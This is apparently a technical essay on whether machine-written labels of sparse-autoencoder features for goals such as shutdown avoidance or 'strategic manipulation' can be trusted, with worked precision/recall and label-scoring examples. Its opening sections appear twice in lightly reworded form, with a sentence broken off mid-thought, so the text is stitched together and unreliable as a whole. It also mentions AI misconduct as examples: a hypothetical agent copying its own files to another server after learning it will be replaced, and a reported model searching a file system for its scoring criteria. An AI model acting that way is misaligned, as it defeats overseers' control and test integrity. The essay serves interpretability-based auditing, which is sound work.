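# Validating natural-language labels of sparse-autoencoder features for goals and intentions

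## Sparse autoencoders, features and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activity from a few active units, called features, out of a very large set. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. A second language model usually writes a short description of each feature, called its label. Some labels name goals and intentions, such as "deception", "power-seeking" or "strategic manipulation". Researchers and AI companies now cite features with such labels to explain why a model acted as it did. The reliability of those explanations depends on whether the labels are correct, and on what counts as correct for a label that names a goal or intention.

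### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. SAEs most often work on vectors from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

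An SAE tries to undo this packing. Write x for an activation vector. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, with one entry per feature:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. In the simplest SAEs σ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A feature fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then turns z back into an approximation of x:

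x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity small, averaged over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term on the left is the reconstruction error. The term on the right is the sparsity penalty, which sums the feature activations and weights them by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every token over all its features, and no single feature would need to correspond to anything. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss and a variant that counts the active features instead of summing their activations. The paper uses the variant on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with a σ that gives each feature its own learned threshold.

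In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) dropped the summed penalty and kept only the k largest entries of z on each token. One advantage is that this method, unlike the penalty, doesn't shrink all activations towards zero. But a feature can be inactive on a token merely because k others scored higher there. Whether a feature is active therefore depends partly on the SAE and its training, not just on the language model.

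In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features fired, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

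An SAE can also miss whole concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. So the lack of a feature for some goal is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

An invented feature, F, has the label "the AI wants to avoid being shut down". It has one row of W_enc, one entry of b_enc and one column of W_dec. If the product of F's encoder row with x is 5.0 on some token, and F's entry of b_enc is −2.0, the sum is 3.0. F then fires with strength 3.0, and the decoder adds three times F's column to the rebuilt vector. If the product is 1.5 on the next token, the sum is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so F contributes nothing.

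*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature's encoder side as reading from the residual stream and its decoder side as writing into it. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also distinguishes between encoder and decoder views of a feature.

A feature's encoder and decoder weights do not always point in the same direction. If all the features' directions were at right angles, the encoder could best detect each feature by using the decoder's direction. Where directions overlap, the encoder also has to avoid responding to other features, so its weights tilt away from the decoder's. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two, where 1 means the same direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder weights as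 the better picture of what a feature represents, because weights that detect a signal well need not resemble it.

Liu and Deng found a sharper split between the encoder and decoder sides of features in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether each side matched a coherent group of tokens, such as the variants of "trust". Encoder matches were very common in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Decoder matches were almost absent at the start but occurred for over half of the features in the final layer. The two Gemma 2 models they tested showed no such split, probably because those models use one shared matrix for incoming and outgoing tokens. The test concerns single tokens, so it provides little evidence about a concept as diffuse as avoiding shutdown. Still, it shows that "what makes F fire" and "what F does" should be treated as separate questions.

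### What a label can claim

Language models write most feature labels because there are too many features for people to label by hand. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to label them. In the automated pipeline described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a phrase to cover them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimated that this pipeline could label a million features for $200. At that rate, labeling all 12 million would cost about $2,400.

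Templeton and colleagues likened the resulting labels to a helpful "variable name". The comparison is apt, and labels can mislead in the same way variable names can. A variable called *total* may hold something other than a total if someone edited the program without renaming it.

A reader of F's label could take it to claim any of three things:

- F fires on text in which an AI wants to avoid being shut down.
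- The concept F stands for is an AI's wish to avoid shutdown, and not some neighbour of it, such as robots in films, or machines being switched off.
- When F is active, it pushes the model's output towards avoiding shutdown.

None of these guarantees the others. F might fire on the right passages only because most of them are science fiction, in which case F represents that genre. F might also represent the right concept but have no effect on what the model does, if later layers don't use F's direction.

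A feature that Templeton and colleagues examined by hand shows that claims about what a feature responds to and claims about what it does need separate evidence. The feature fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python function and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It also fired on code that divided by zero but not on typos in English prose, so it was not a typo feature. They settled on "code error" as the concept, but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error. These tests covered only what the feature responded to. To test its effect on the model's output, they forced it to a high value on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there.

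Few labels get that much attention. For some features, the usual kind of label, based on inputs, is the wrong kind. Paulo and colleagues describe one such feature in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

### Precision and recall

The claim about firing is the easiest to quantify. Suppose F fires on 100 texts in a corpus, and a careful reader judges that 80 of them fit the label. The feature's precision is the share of its firings that fit the label, here 80/100 = 0.80. Suppose the reader then searches the whole corpus and finds 200 texts in which an AI wants to avoid being shut down, including those 80. The feature's recall is the share of fitting texts on which it fires, here 80/200 = 0.40.

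Precision and recall both depend on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations matched their labels better than weak ones did. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If only the 20 texts that activate F most strongly count, and all 20 fit the label, precision rises to 1.00 and recall drops to 0.10. Checking only the strongest examples would therefore make the feature appear to match its label perfectly.

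Precision and recall also swap meanings between papers. F's precision and recall come from grading the feature against the label, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Gao and colleagues grade the label as a predictor of the feature, which gives F's label a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80. They mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. They describe that explanation as having good recall and poor precision. If the unit is graded against the label "stop" instead, it has excellent precision and poor recall.

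Low recall is the harder fault to notice, because a list of firings can't contain the texts a feature missed. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for these misses by having a language model write ten new texts resembling the ones that activated each feature, then counting how many make it fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated texts don't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of a sample of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real activating texts, without being told which were which. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a general one on some of the texts the general one would be expected to cover.

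Six per cent may sound reassuring, but I doubt it carries over to features like F.

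## Sparse autoencoders, features and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a language model's internal activity from a few active units, called features, drawn from a very large set. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. A second language model usually writes a short description of each feature, called its label. Some labels name goals and intentions, such as "deception", "power-seeking" or "strategic manipulation". Researchers and AI companies now cite features with such labels to explain why a model acted as it did. The value of these explanations depends on whether the labels are right, and on what "right" means for a label that names a goal or intention.

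### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. SAEs most often work on vectors from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The numbers are hard to interpret individually because most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each concept.

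An SAE tries to undo this packing. Write x for an activation vector. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, with one entry per feature:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc is a vector of learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. In the simplest SAEs σ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A feature fires on a token when its entry in z is above zero. The decoder then turns z back into an approximation of x:

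x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity small, averaged over a great many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations and multiplies the sum by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every token over all its features, and no single feature would need to correspond to anything. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this loss in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, along with a variant that counts the active features instead of summing their activations. They used the variant on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with a σ that gives each feature its own learned threshold.

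Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and instead kept only the k largest entries of z on each token. The summed penalty shrinks all activations towards zero, and their method avoids this. But a feature can then be inactive on a token merely because k others had larger values there. Whether a feature fires therefore depends partly on the SAE and its training, not only on the language model.

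In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

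An SAE can also have no feature for a concept that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. So the lack of a feature for some goal is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that goal.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

An invented feature, F, has the label "the AI wants to avoid being shut down". It has one row of W_enc, one column of W_dec and one entry of b_enc, which is −2.0. On one token, the product of F's encoder row with x is 5.0. Adding −2.0 gives 3.0, so F fires with strength 3.0, and the decoder adds three times F's column to the rebuilt vector. On the next token, the product is 1.5, so the sum is −0.5. The ReLU turns this into zero, and F contributes nothing.

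A feature has an encoder side and a decoder side. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the first as reading from the residual stream and the second as writing into it. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, also distinguishes an encoder view of a feature from a decoder view.

A feature's encoder and decoder weights can point in different directions. They would align if all the features' directions were at right angles, since the best way to detect a direction would then be to project onto it. Where directions overlap, the encoder also has to avoid responding to neighbouring features, so its weights tilt away from the decoder's. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between the two, where 1 means the same direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in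 *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder weights as the better guide to what a feature represents, for the related reason that weights that are good at detecting a signal need not resemble it.

Liu and Deng found a sharper split in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested whether each side of a feature aligned with a coherent group of tokens, such as the variants of "trust". Encoder-side alignment was very common in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while decoder-side alignment was nearly absent at the start and held for over half of the features in the final layer. The two Gemma 2 models they tested showed no such split, as expected of models that use the same matrix for incoming and outgoing tokens. The test also concerns single tokens, so it can't settle much about a concept as diffuse as avoiding shutdown. Still, the result is reason enough to treat "what makes F fire"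 and "what F does" as separate questions.

### What a label can claim

Language models write most labels because there are too many features for people to label by hand. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that did. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need a century to label them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a phrase to describe them. The paper estimates that this pipeline could label a million features for $200. At that rate, labeling all 12 million would cost about $2,400.

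Templeton and colleagues likened the resulting labels to a helpful "variable name". The comparison is apt, but variable names can mislead. A variable called *total* may hold something else after someone edits the program, and a feature's label may likewise not match what the feature represents.

A reader of F's label could take it to claim any of three things:

- F fires on text in which an AI wants to avoid being shut down.
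- The concept F stands for is an AI's wish to avoid shutdown, and not some neighbour of it, such as robots in films or machines losing power.
- When F is active, it pushes the model's output towards avoiding shutdown.

None of these guarantees the others. F might fire on the right passages only because most of them are science fiction, in which case it represents the genre. F might also represent exactly the right concept but not affect the model's behavior, if later layers don't use that direction.

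One feature that Templeton and colleagues examined by hand shows how much work it takes to support each claim about a feature. It fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python function and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It also fired on code that divided by zero but not on typos in English prose, so it was not a typo feature. They settled on "code error" as the concept, and added that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error. These tests showed only what the feature responded to. To find out how it affected the model's output, they forced it to a high value on a prompt with correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there.

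Few labels get that much attention. Labels are usually based on the inputs that activate a feature, and for some features this is the wrong kind of label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

### Precision and recall

The claim about firing is the easiest to quantify. Suppose F fires on 100 texts in a corpus, and a careful reader judges that 80 of them fit the label. The feature's precision is the share of its firings that fit the label, here 80/100 = 0.80. Suppose the reader then goes through the whole corpus and finds 200 texts in which an AI wants to avoid being shut down, including those 80. The feature's recall is the share of fitting texts on which it fires, here 80/200 = 0.40.

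Precision and recall both depend on how strong an activation must be to count as firing. Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations matched their labels well and weak ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. If only F's 20 strongest texts count, and all 20 fit the label, precision rises to 1.00 and recall drops to 0.10, so the label will look perfect to someone who checks only those texts.

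Papers also differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. F's precision and recall grade the feature against the label, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. Gao and colleagues grade the label as a predictor of the feature, so they would give F's label a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80. They mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still earned a high score. They describe this explanation as having good recall and poor precision. Under Jørgensen and Hansen's usage, the feature has excellent precision for "stop" and poor recall.

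Low recall is the harder fault to notice, because a list of the texts that activate a feature leaves out the texts it missed. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for these misses by having a language model write ten new texts for each feature, resembling the ones that activated it, and counting how many made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who didn't know which texts had failed judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. One known cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature fires instead of a general one on some of the texts the general feature should cover.

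The figure of six per cent of features probably understates the problem for features like F. Tian and colleagues kept only features that still fired when they cut each passage to about ten tokens on either side, and a motive often takes longer than that to become clear. They also worked without labels. When they added machine-written labels to the instructions in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general. If so, recall measured against the label itself would be even lower.

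### Scheming, and the price of a wrong label

Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. "Covert" means that the system hides its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight, and "misaligned" means that its goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses the word this way, and the annotation guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) uses it almost the same way. In an older, narrower sense from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a schemer is an AI that performs well in training to gain power later.

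Carlsmith also explains why evidence from inside the model would be useful. A schemer pretends to be aligned on tests designed to reveal its motives, so good behaviour on them doesn't distinguish it from an aligned model. A feature labelled with a motive seems to offer evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

That is also why a mistake here matters. If a feature labeled "Python" fires on Perl instead, anyone who looks at the code can see the error, and it does little harm in the meantime. The reader turned to F because the model's words and actions left the question open, so they have little to correct its label with. F can fire on texts that don't fit its label, or fail to fire on texts that do. At a recall of 0.40, it misses six in ten of the texts that fit, so F not firing gives an auditor very little evidence of a clean result.

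The false alarm is the more familiar case. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's capabilities and risks, described a "strategic manipulation" feature that fired while an early version of the model searched a file system for the criteria that would decide its score. According to the card, staff had set aside groups of transcripts in which a feature fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reported that the worst examples came from early versions, but its subheading treated the label as a motive by stating that AI "can hide intent".

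People make this step easily. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point to people's well-documented habit of attributing beliefs and desires to animals and machines that act a little like them. They also break the charge of scheming into separate claims: the system has goals that diverge from human ones, it pursues them without instruction, it knows they are unwelcome and hides them, and it knows it is an AI that people can train. F's label concerns at most the first of these claims.

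Even there, a precision of 1.00 wouldn't be enough. A text counts towards precision if some AI in it wants to avoid being shut down, so a review of a film about a frightened computer would count. Templeton and colleagues made the same point about features for dangerous AI that became active when people asked Claude about itself, noting that the model might use them to explain that it is harmless. F could fire just as strongly while a model truthfully writes that it doesn't object to being switched off.

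## How labels are written from top-activating examples

A language model, called the explainer, writes a label like F's using only a few dozen short passages. It usually isn't given the feature's weights or any text on which the feature stays inactive. The passages may therefore misrepresent what the feature responds to, and the explainer may generalise badly from them.

### The pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method to neurons, using GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 in GPT-2. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 and picked the five that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received these excerpts as lists of tokens with their activations and wrote a short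 description of each neuron. Just over 1,000 of the labels (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more when GPT-4 used them to predict the neurons' activations. OpenAI's summary of the work describes most of the neurons with these high-scoring labels as not very interesting.

SAE features are less mixed than neurons, and Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to them and released the code. Their pipeline has six steps:

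1. Run a corpus through the model and the SAE. They used 10 million tokens from a public training corpus called RedPajama, in pieces of 256 tokens.
2. Record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
3. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires somewhere.
4. Mark the active tokens in each passage, and list their activation strengths after it.
5. Give the passages to the explainer, in their case Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with instructions to describe concisely what they have in common.
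6. Keep the last line of the reply as the label.

For F, one of the 40 passages might describe how a ship's computer begged the crew not to *switch it off*, with those three words marked and the activation strength given after each. The explainer would read 39 similar passages and reply with a label such as "the AI wants to avoid being shut down".

Thirty-two tokens is about two dozen English words. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those features for later work. Suppose an AI agent learns at the start of a task that a new model will replace it, and a thousand tokens later copies its own files to another server. The 32 tokens around the copying would show a file command and little else.

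The layout of the prompt mattered mainly for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's token-by-token lists with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. Five of them rated the resulting labels without knowing which layout had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, labels from ordinary text averaged 4.3 out of 5 and labels from the lists averaged 3.5. With GPT-4, both averaged about 4.4. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help much. In an early report on the open pipeline in July 2024, the research group EleutherAI found that it led models to dwell on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

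### Strong and weak activations

Bills and colleagues used only the strongest excerpts, a reasonable start because strong activations tend to match a feature's concept best. But F might reach 9 in a story about a robot and 3 in many other texts, and a label written from such stories would cover only its strongest activations.

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was mislabeled from its top-activating examples. Given only those examples, the explainer produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it produced a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television series. The feature was therefore responding partly to a string of letters. They tested both labels with fuzzing and detection, which measure how well a label predicts where a feature fires. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.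 The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the broader label scored 0.95 and 0.93.

Wider sampling can also make labels worse. For another feature, the explainer used the top examples to write a label about food, particularly leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When given examples from the whole range, it wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Presumably the weak activations were too varied for it to identify the food theme.

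Paulo and colleagues compared labels for more than 500 features and found that those written from examples across the activation range scored slightly higher on two of three tests than those written from only the top examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 with examples from every tenth of the range and 0.73 with only the top ones. For detection, the medians were 0.74 and 0.72. On the third test, which needs less compute, labels from the top examples scored higher. These gaps are small compared with the differences between features. Labels from top examples were more accurate on texts where the feature doesn't fire, but their accuracy fell faster as activations got weaker.

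The number of examples mattered about as much as their source. Median fuzzing scores rose from 0.73 with ten examples to 0.76 with forty, and sixty did no better. Most published labels come from a single draw of passages, and which passages are drawn may matter as well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) collected five independent labels for each feature, each written by an explainer from ten passages drawn at random from the feature's top 100.

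Some recent work uses both strong and weak examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, then tests the label on separate articles. The older practice of using only top examples continues, including in safety monitoring. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that uses SAE features to predict whether an AI agent is about to take a risky action, and a language model labelled a handful of the important features from their top-activating examples.

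An auditor can rarely choose how strongly a feature fires. If a feature fires at an activation of 3 in an agent's transcript, but its label was written from stories in which it reached 9, nobody has checked that the label describes what the feature responds to at 3.

### What the corpus contains

A passage can become a top-activating example only if it is in the corpus, so the choice of corpus can affect the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to encode a single, simple concept when it encoded something far more complex. The pattern in a neuron's activations could change from one dataset to another, so someone who looked at only one corpus might find a simple pattern and have no reason to doubt it.

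The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons, which are directions in BERT's activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of that space. If sentences with similar meanings lie near each other, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. They also attribute it to commonly used corpora, which cover only a narrow range of the sentences that English allows.

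I would not assume this result holds as strongly for SAE features, mainly because of a comparison that Paulo and colleagues ran.

 

Labels for the features of an untrained SAE, whose directions are random, had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE. Trained features therefore have a regularity that random directions lack. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores were similar whether the passages came from RedPajama or from the Pile, a more varied collection. But their pipeline draws the passages for writing and testing a label from the same corpus, so a label that holds only within that corpus would still score well.

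Varied text gives some protection against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a pattern in the top examples is more meaningful when they come from several parts of a mixed corpus such as the Pile, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

F is vulnerable to this problem. If the corpus contains a lot of science fiction about machines, F's strongest examples will be scenes in which a computer pleads with its crew or locks the door to the server room, and the label will be "the AI wants to avoid being shut down". In a corpus of technical support forums, the top examples might be posts about programs that keep running after the user tries to close them, and the label might be "processes that won't terminate". In local news, the top examples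 might be stories about workers fighting the closure of a factory. The label from each corpus could accurately describe what the explainer read, but only the first would alarm an auditor, and whether the auditor saw it would depend on which corpus was used.

The corpus also determines which features get a label. In one SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on their RedPajama sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, 1% never fired. A feature that responds mainly to transcripts of AI agents could easily go unlabeled, because ordinary web text contains few such transcripts.

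### General stories and narrow triggers

Even with good passages, the explainer tends to describe them too generally. Leo Gao of OpenAI noticed this in the original work on neurons, according to the contributions list of Bills and colleagues. It happens partly because the standard pipeline shows the explainer only passages on which the feature fires, which can't be used to rule out a label that is too broad. If a feature fires only on passages about the programming language Dart, for example, the label "programming" fits all of them. Ruling it out requires a programming passage on which the feature doesn't fire.

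The instructions add to this effect. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to summarise the patterns in the examples and say that it needn't mention uninformative examples. If 30 of F's 40 passages are about robots and ten are about factories, the explainer may leave out the factories. Their prompt also includes a worked example with three passages, which contain the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Three passages are weak evidence for the part about sentiment, since a feature for idioms in general would fire just as well on negative ones.

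The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* instructs the explainer to report when a pattern is unclear. Explainers don't always have that option, or use it. On Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their labels, one unit in a close relative of an SAE was most active on ten tokens that included "Lookout", "something", "time", "DIAG" and four cases of "locked". The explainer, a small Gemini model, generated a series of theories about words and their expected continuations but never settled on one, and the site displays the whole unfinished deliberation in place of a label. The failure is easy to spot here, but it would have been harder to notice if the explainer had produced a confident phrase from the same ten tokens.

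*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases in which a plausible label missed a narrow trigger. Neuronpedia's default label for a feature in Gemma 2 9B described coding syntax related to web development. When a language model wrote a sentence to fit that label, about a button in an HTML template, the feature didn't fire, but a sentence about Dart's core library activated it at 135.5. GPT-5 labelled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs ("checks", "signs", "sends") didn't activate the feature, while a list of invented film titles containing the word "Hates" activated it at 12.4. "Hates" fits GPT-5's label, but the label didn't predict which verbs of that kind would activate the feature.

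The replacement labels may not be exactly right either. The sentence for the second feature contained both the word "Hates" and film titles, so we can't tell from it whether the feature would activate without the titles. Both sentences activated their features more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records, where the highest activations were 80.6 for the Dart feature and 3.0 for the "Hates" feature. If the measurements are comparable, the stored top examples activated the features far less than other text can.

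For F, the narrow trigger might be the word "deactivate" in dialogue. Fictional characters who say it are often talking about a machine that wants to stay on, so a label about the machine's wishes would fit every passage the explainer read.

One remedy is to also show the explainer text that doesn't activate the feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups the passages by activation strength and adds a group of documents in which the feature is inactive. In 2023, OpenAI raised the scores another way. It had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to a label it had written, measured the neuron's activations on them, and let GPT-4 revise the label.

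### Training the explainer on activations

He and colleagues built that kind of feedback into the explainer's training, which has two stages. They prompt the explainer to describe what a feature represents and, instead of giving it passages, insert the feature's decoder column into the explainer's activations at a placeholder token in the prompt.

In the first, the explainer learns to imitate Neuronpedia's default labels for 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the model. This teaches it to turn a vector into a description, but it also learns the labels' faults. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a similar later system, has a language model grade the reference labels and give lower grades to vague ones such as "things" or "important words".

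In the second stage, the explainer writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand features. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these through the target model. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is usually the best of the candidates that score at least 15% lower, so that the explainer learns from candidates that are nearly as good. Training then makes the explainer more likely to write the preferred label and less likely to write the rejected one. The researchers run this stage twice, and the improved explainer writes the candidates the second time.

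One feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows the effect. After the imitation round alone, its label was about naval ships and their specifications, and none of the ten sentences written from that label activated the feature strongly. After both rounds, the label was about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships and the fates of others. All ten sentences written from this second label activated the feature strongly.

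He and colleagues ran this test on 300 unseen features in each layer. They counted a sentence as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. The table gives the share of successes in three of the six layers they compared.

| Source of the label | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 21% | 34% | 16% |
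| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 39% | 54% | 19% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 56% | 19% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 58% | 27% |

In the Llama layer, using a stronger explainer was enough to get most of the improvement over the default labels. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored about the same as Llama 70B's. Differences between the tests may explain this, since a vague label can help a scorer sort existing passages but gives poor guidance for writing a new one. Even the trained explainer's labels succeeded only about a quarter of the time in layer 22 of the larger Gemma model, compared with 54% in layer 10.

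The new labels also helped people more. Three annotators each read labels for 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two similar texts activated it. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with the default ones. Guessing would have given about 25, so the default labels, which visitors to Neuronpedia are likely to see, helped only modestly.

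When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to ten, the labels became more useful for generating texts that activate the feature, but they described its effect on the model's output less well. They conclude that selecting for the strongest activation narrows a label's meaning. Suppose the candidates for F include "robots begging for their lives in science fiction" and "an AI's preference for continuing to run". If the robot stories activate F at 9 and texts matching the second label activate it at 5, training with this reward will favour the label about robots, even if F fires reliably on both.

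## Scoring a label by whether it predicts where the feature fires

A label written from 40 passages is a guess about where else the feature might fire. Researchers test the guess by giving the label to a language model called the scorer, along with text that the explainer hasn't read. The scorer predicts what the feature does on that text, and the label gets a high score if the predictions match the recorded activations.

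According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate current practice. OpenAI's uses simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token. EleutherAI's relies mainly on detection, in which the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the feature, but also offers fuzzing, in which the scorer judges a few marked tokens. The choice of method matters for a feature like F because a passage can express a wish to avoid shutdown without any particular word expressing it.

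### Simulation

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to grade its labels for neurons. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one, so 70% on 9 and 30% on 8 makes 8.7. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

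r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

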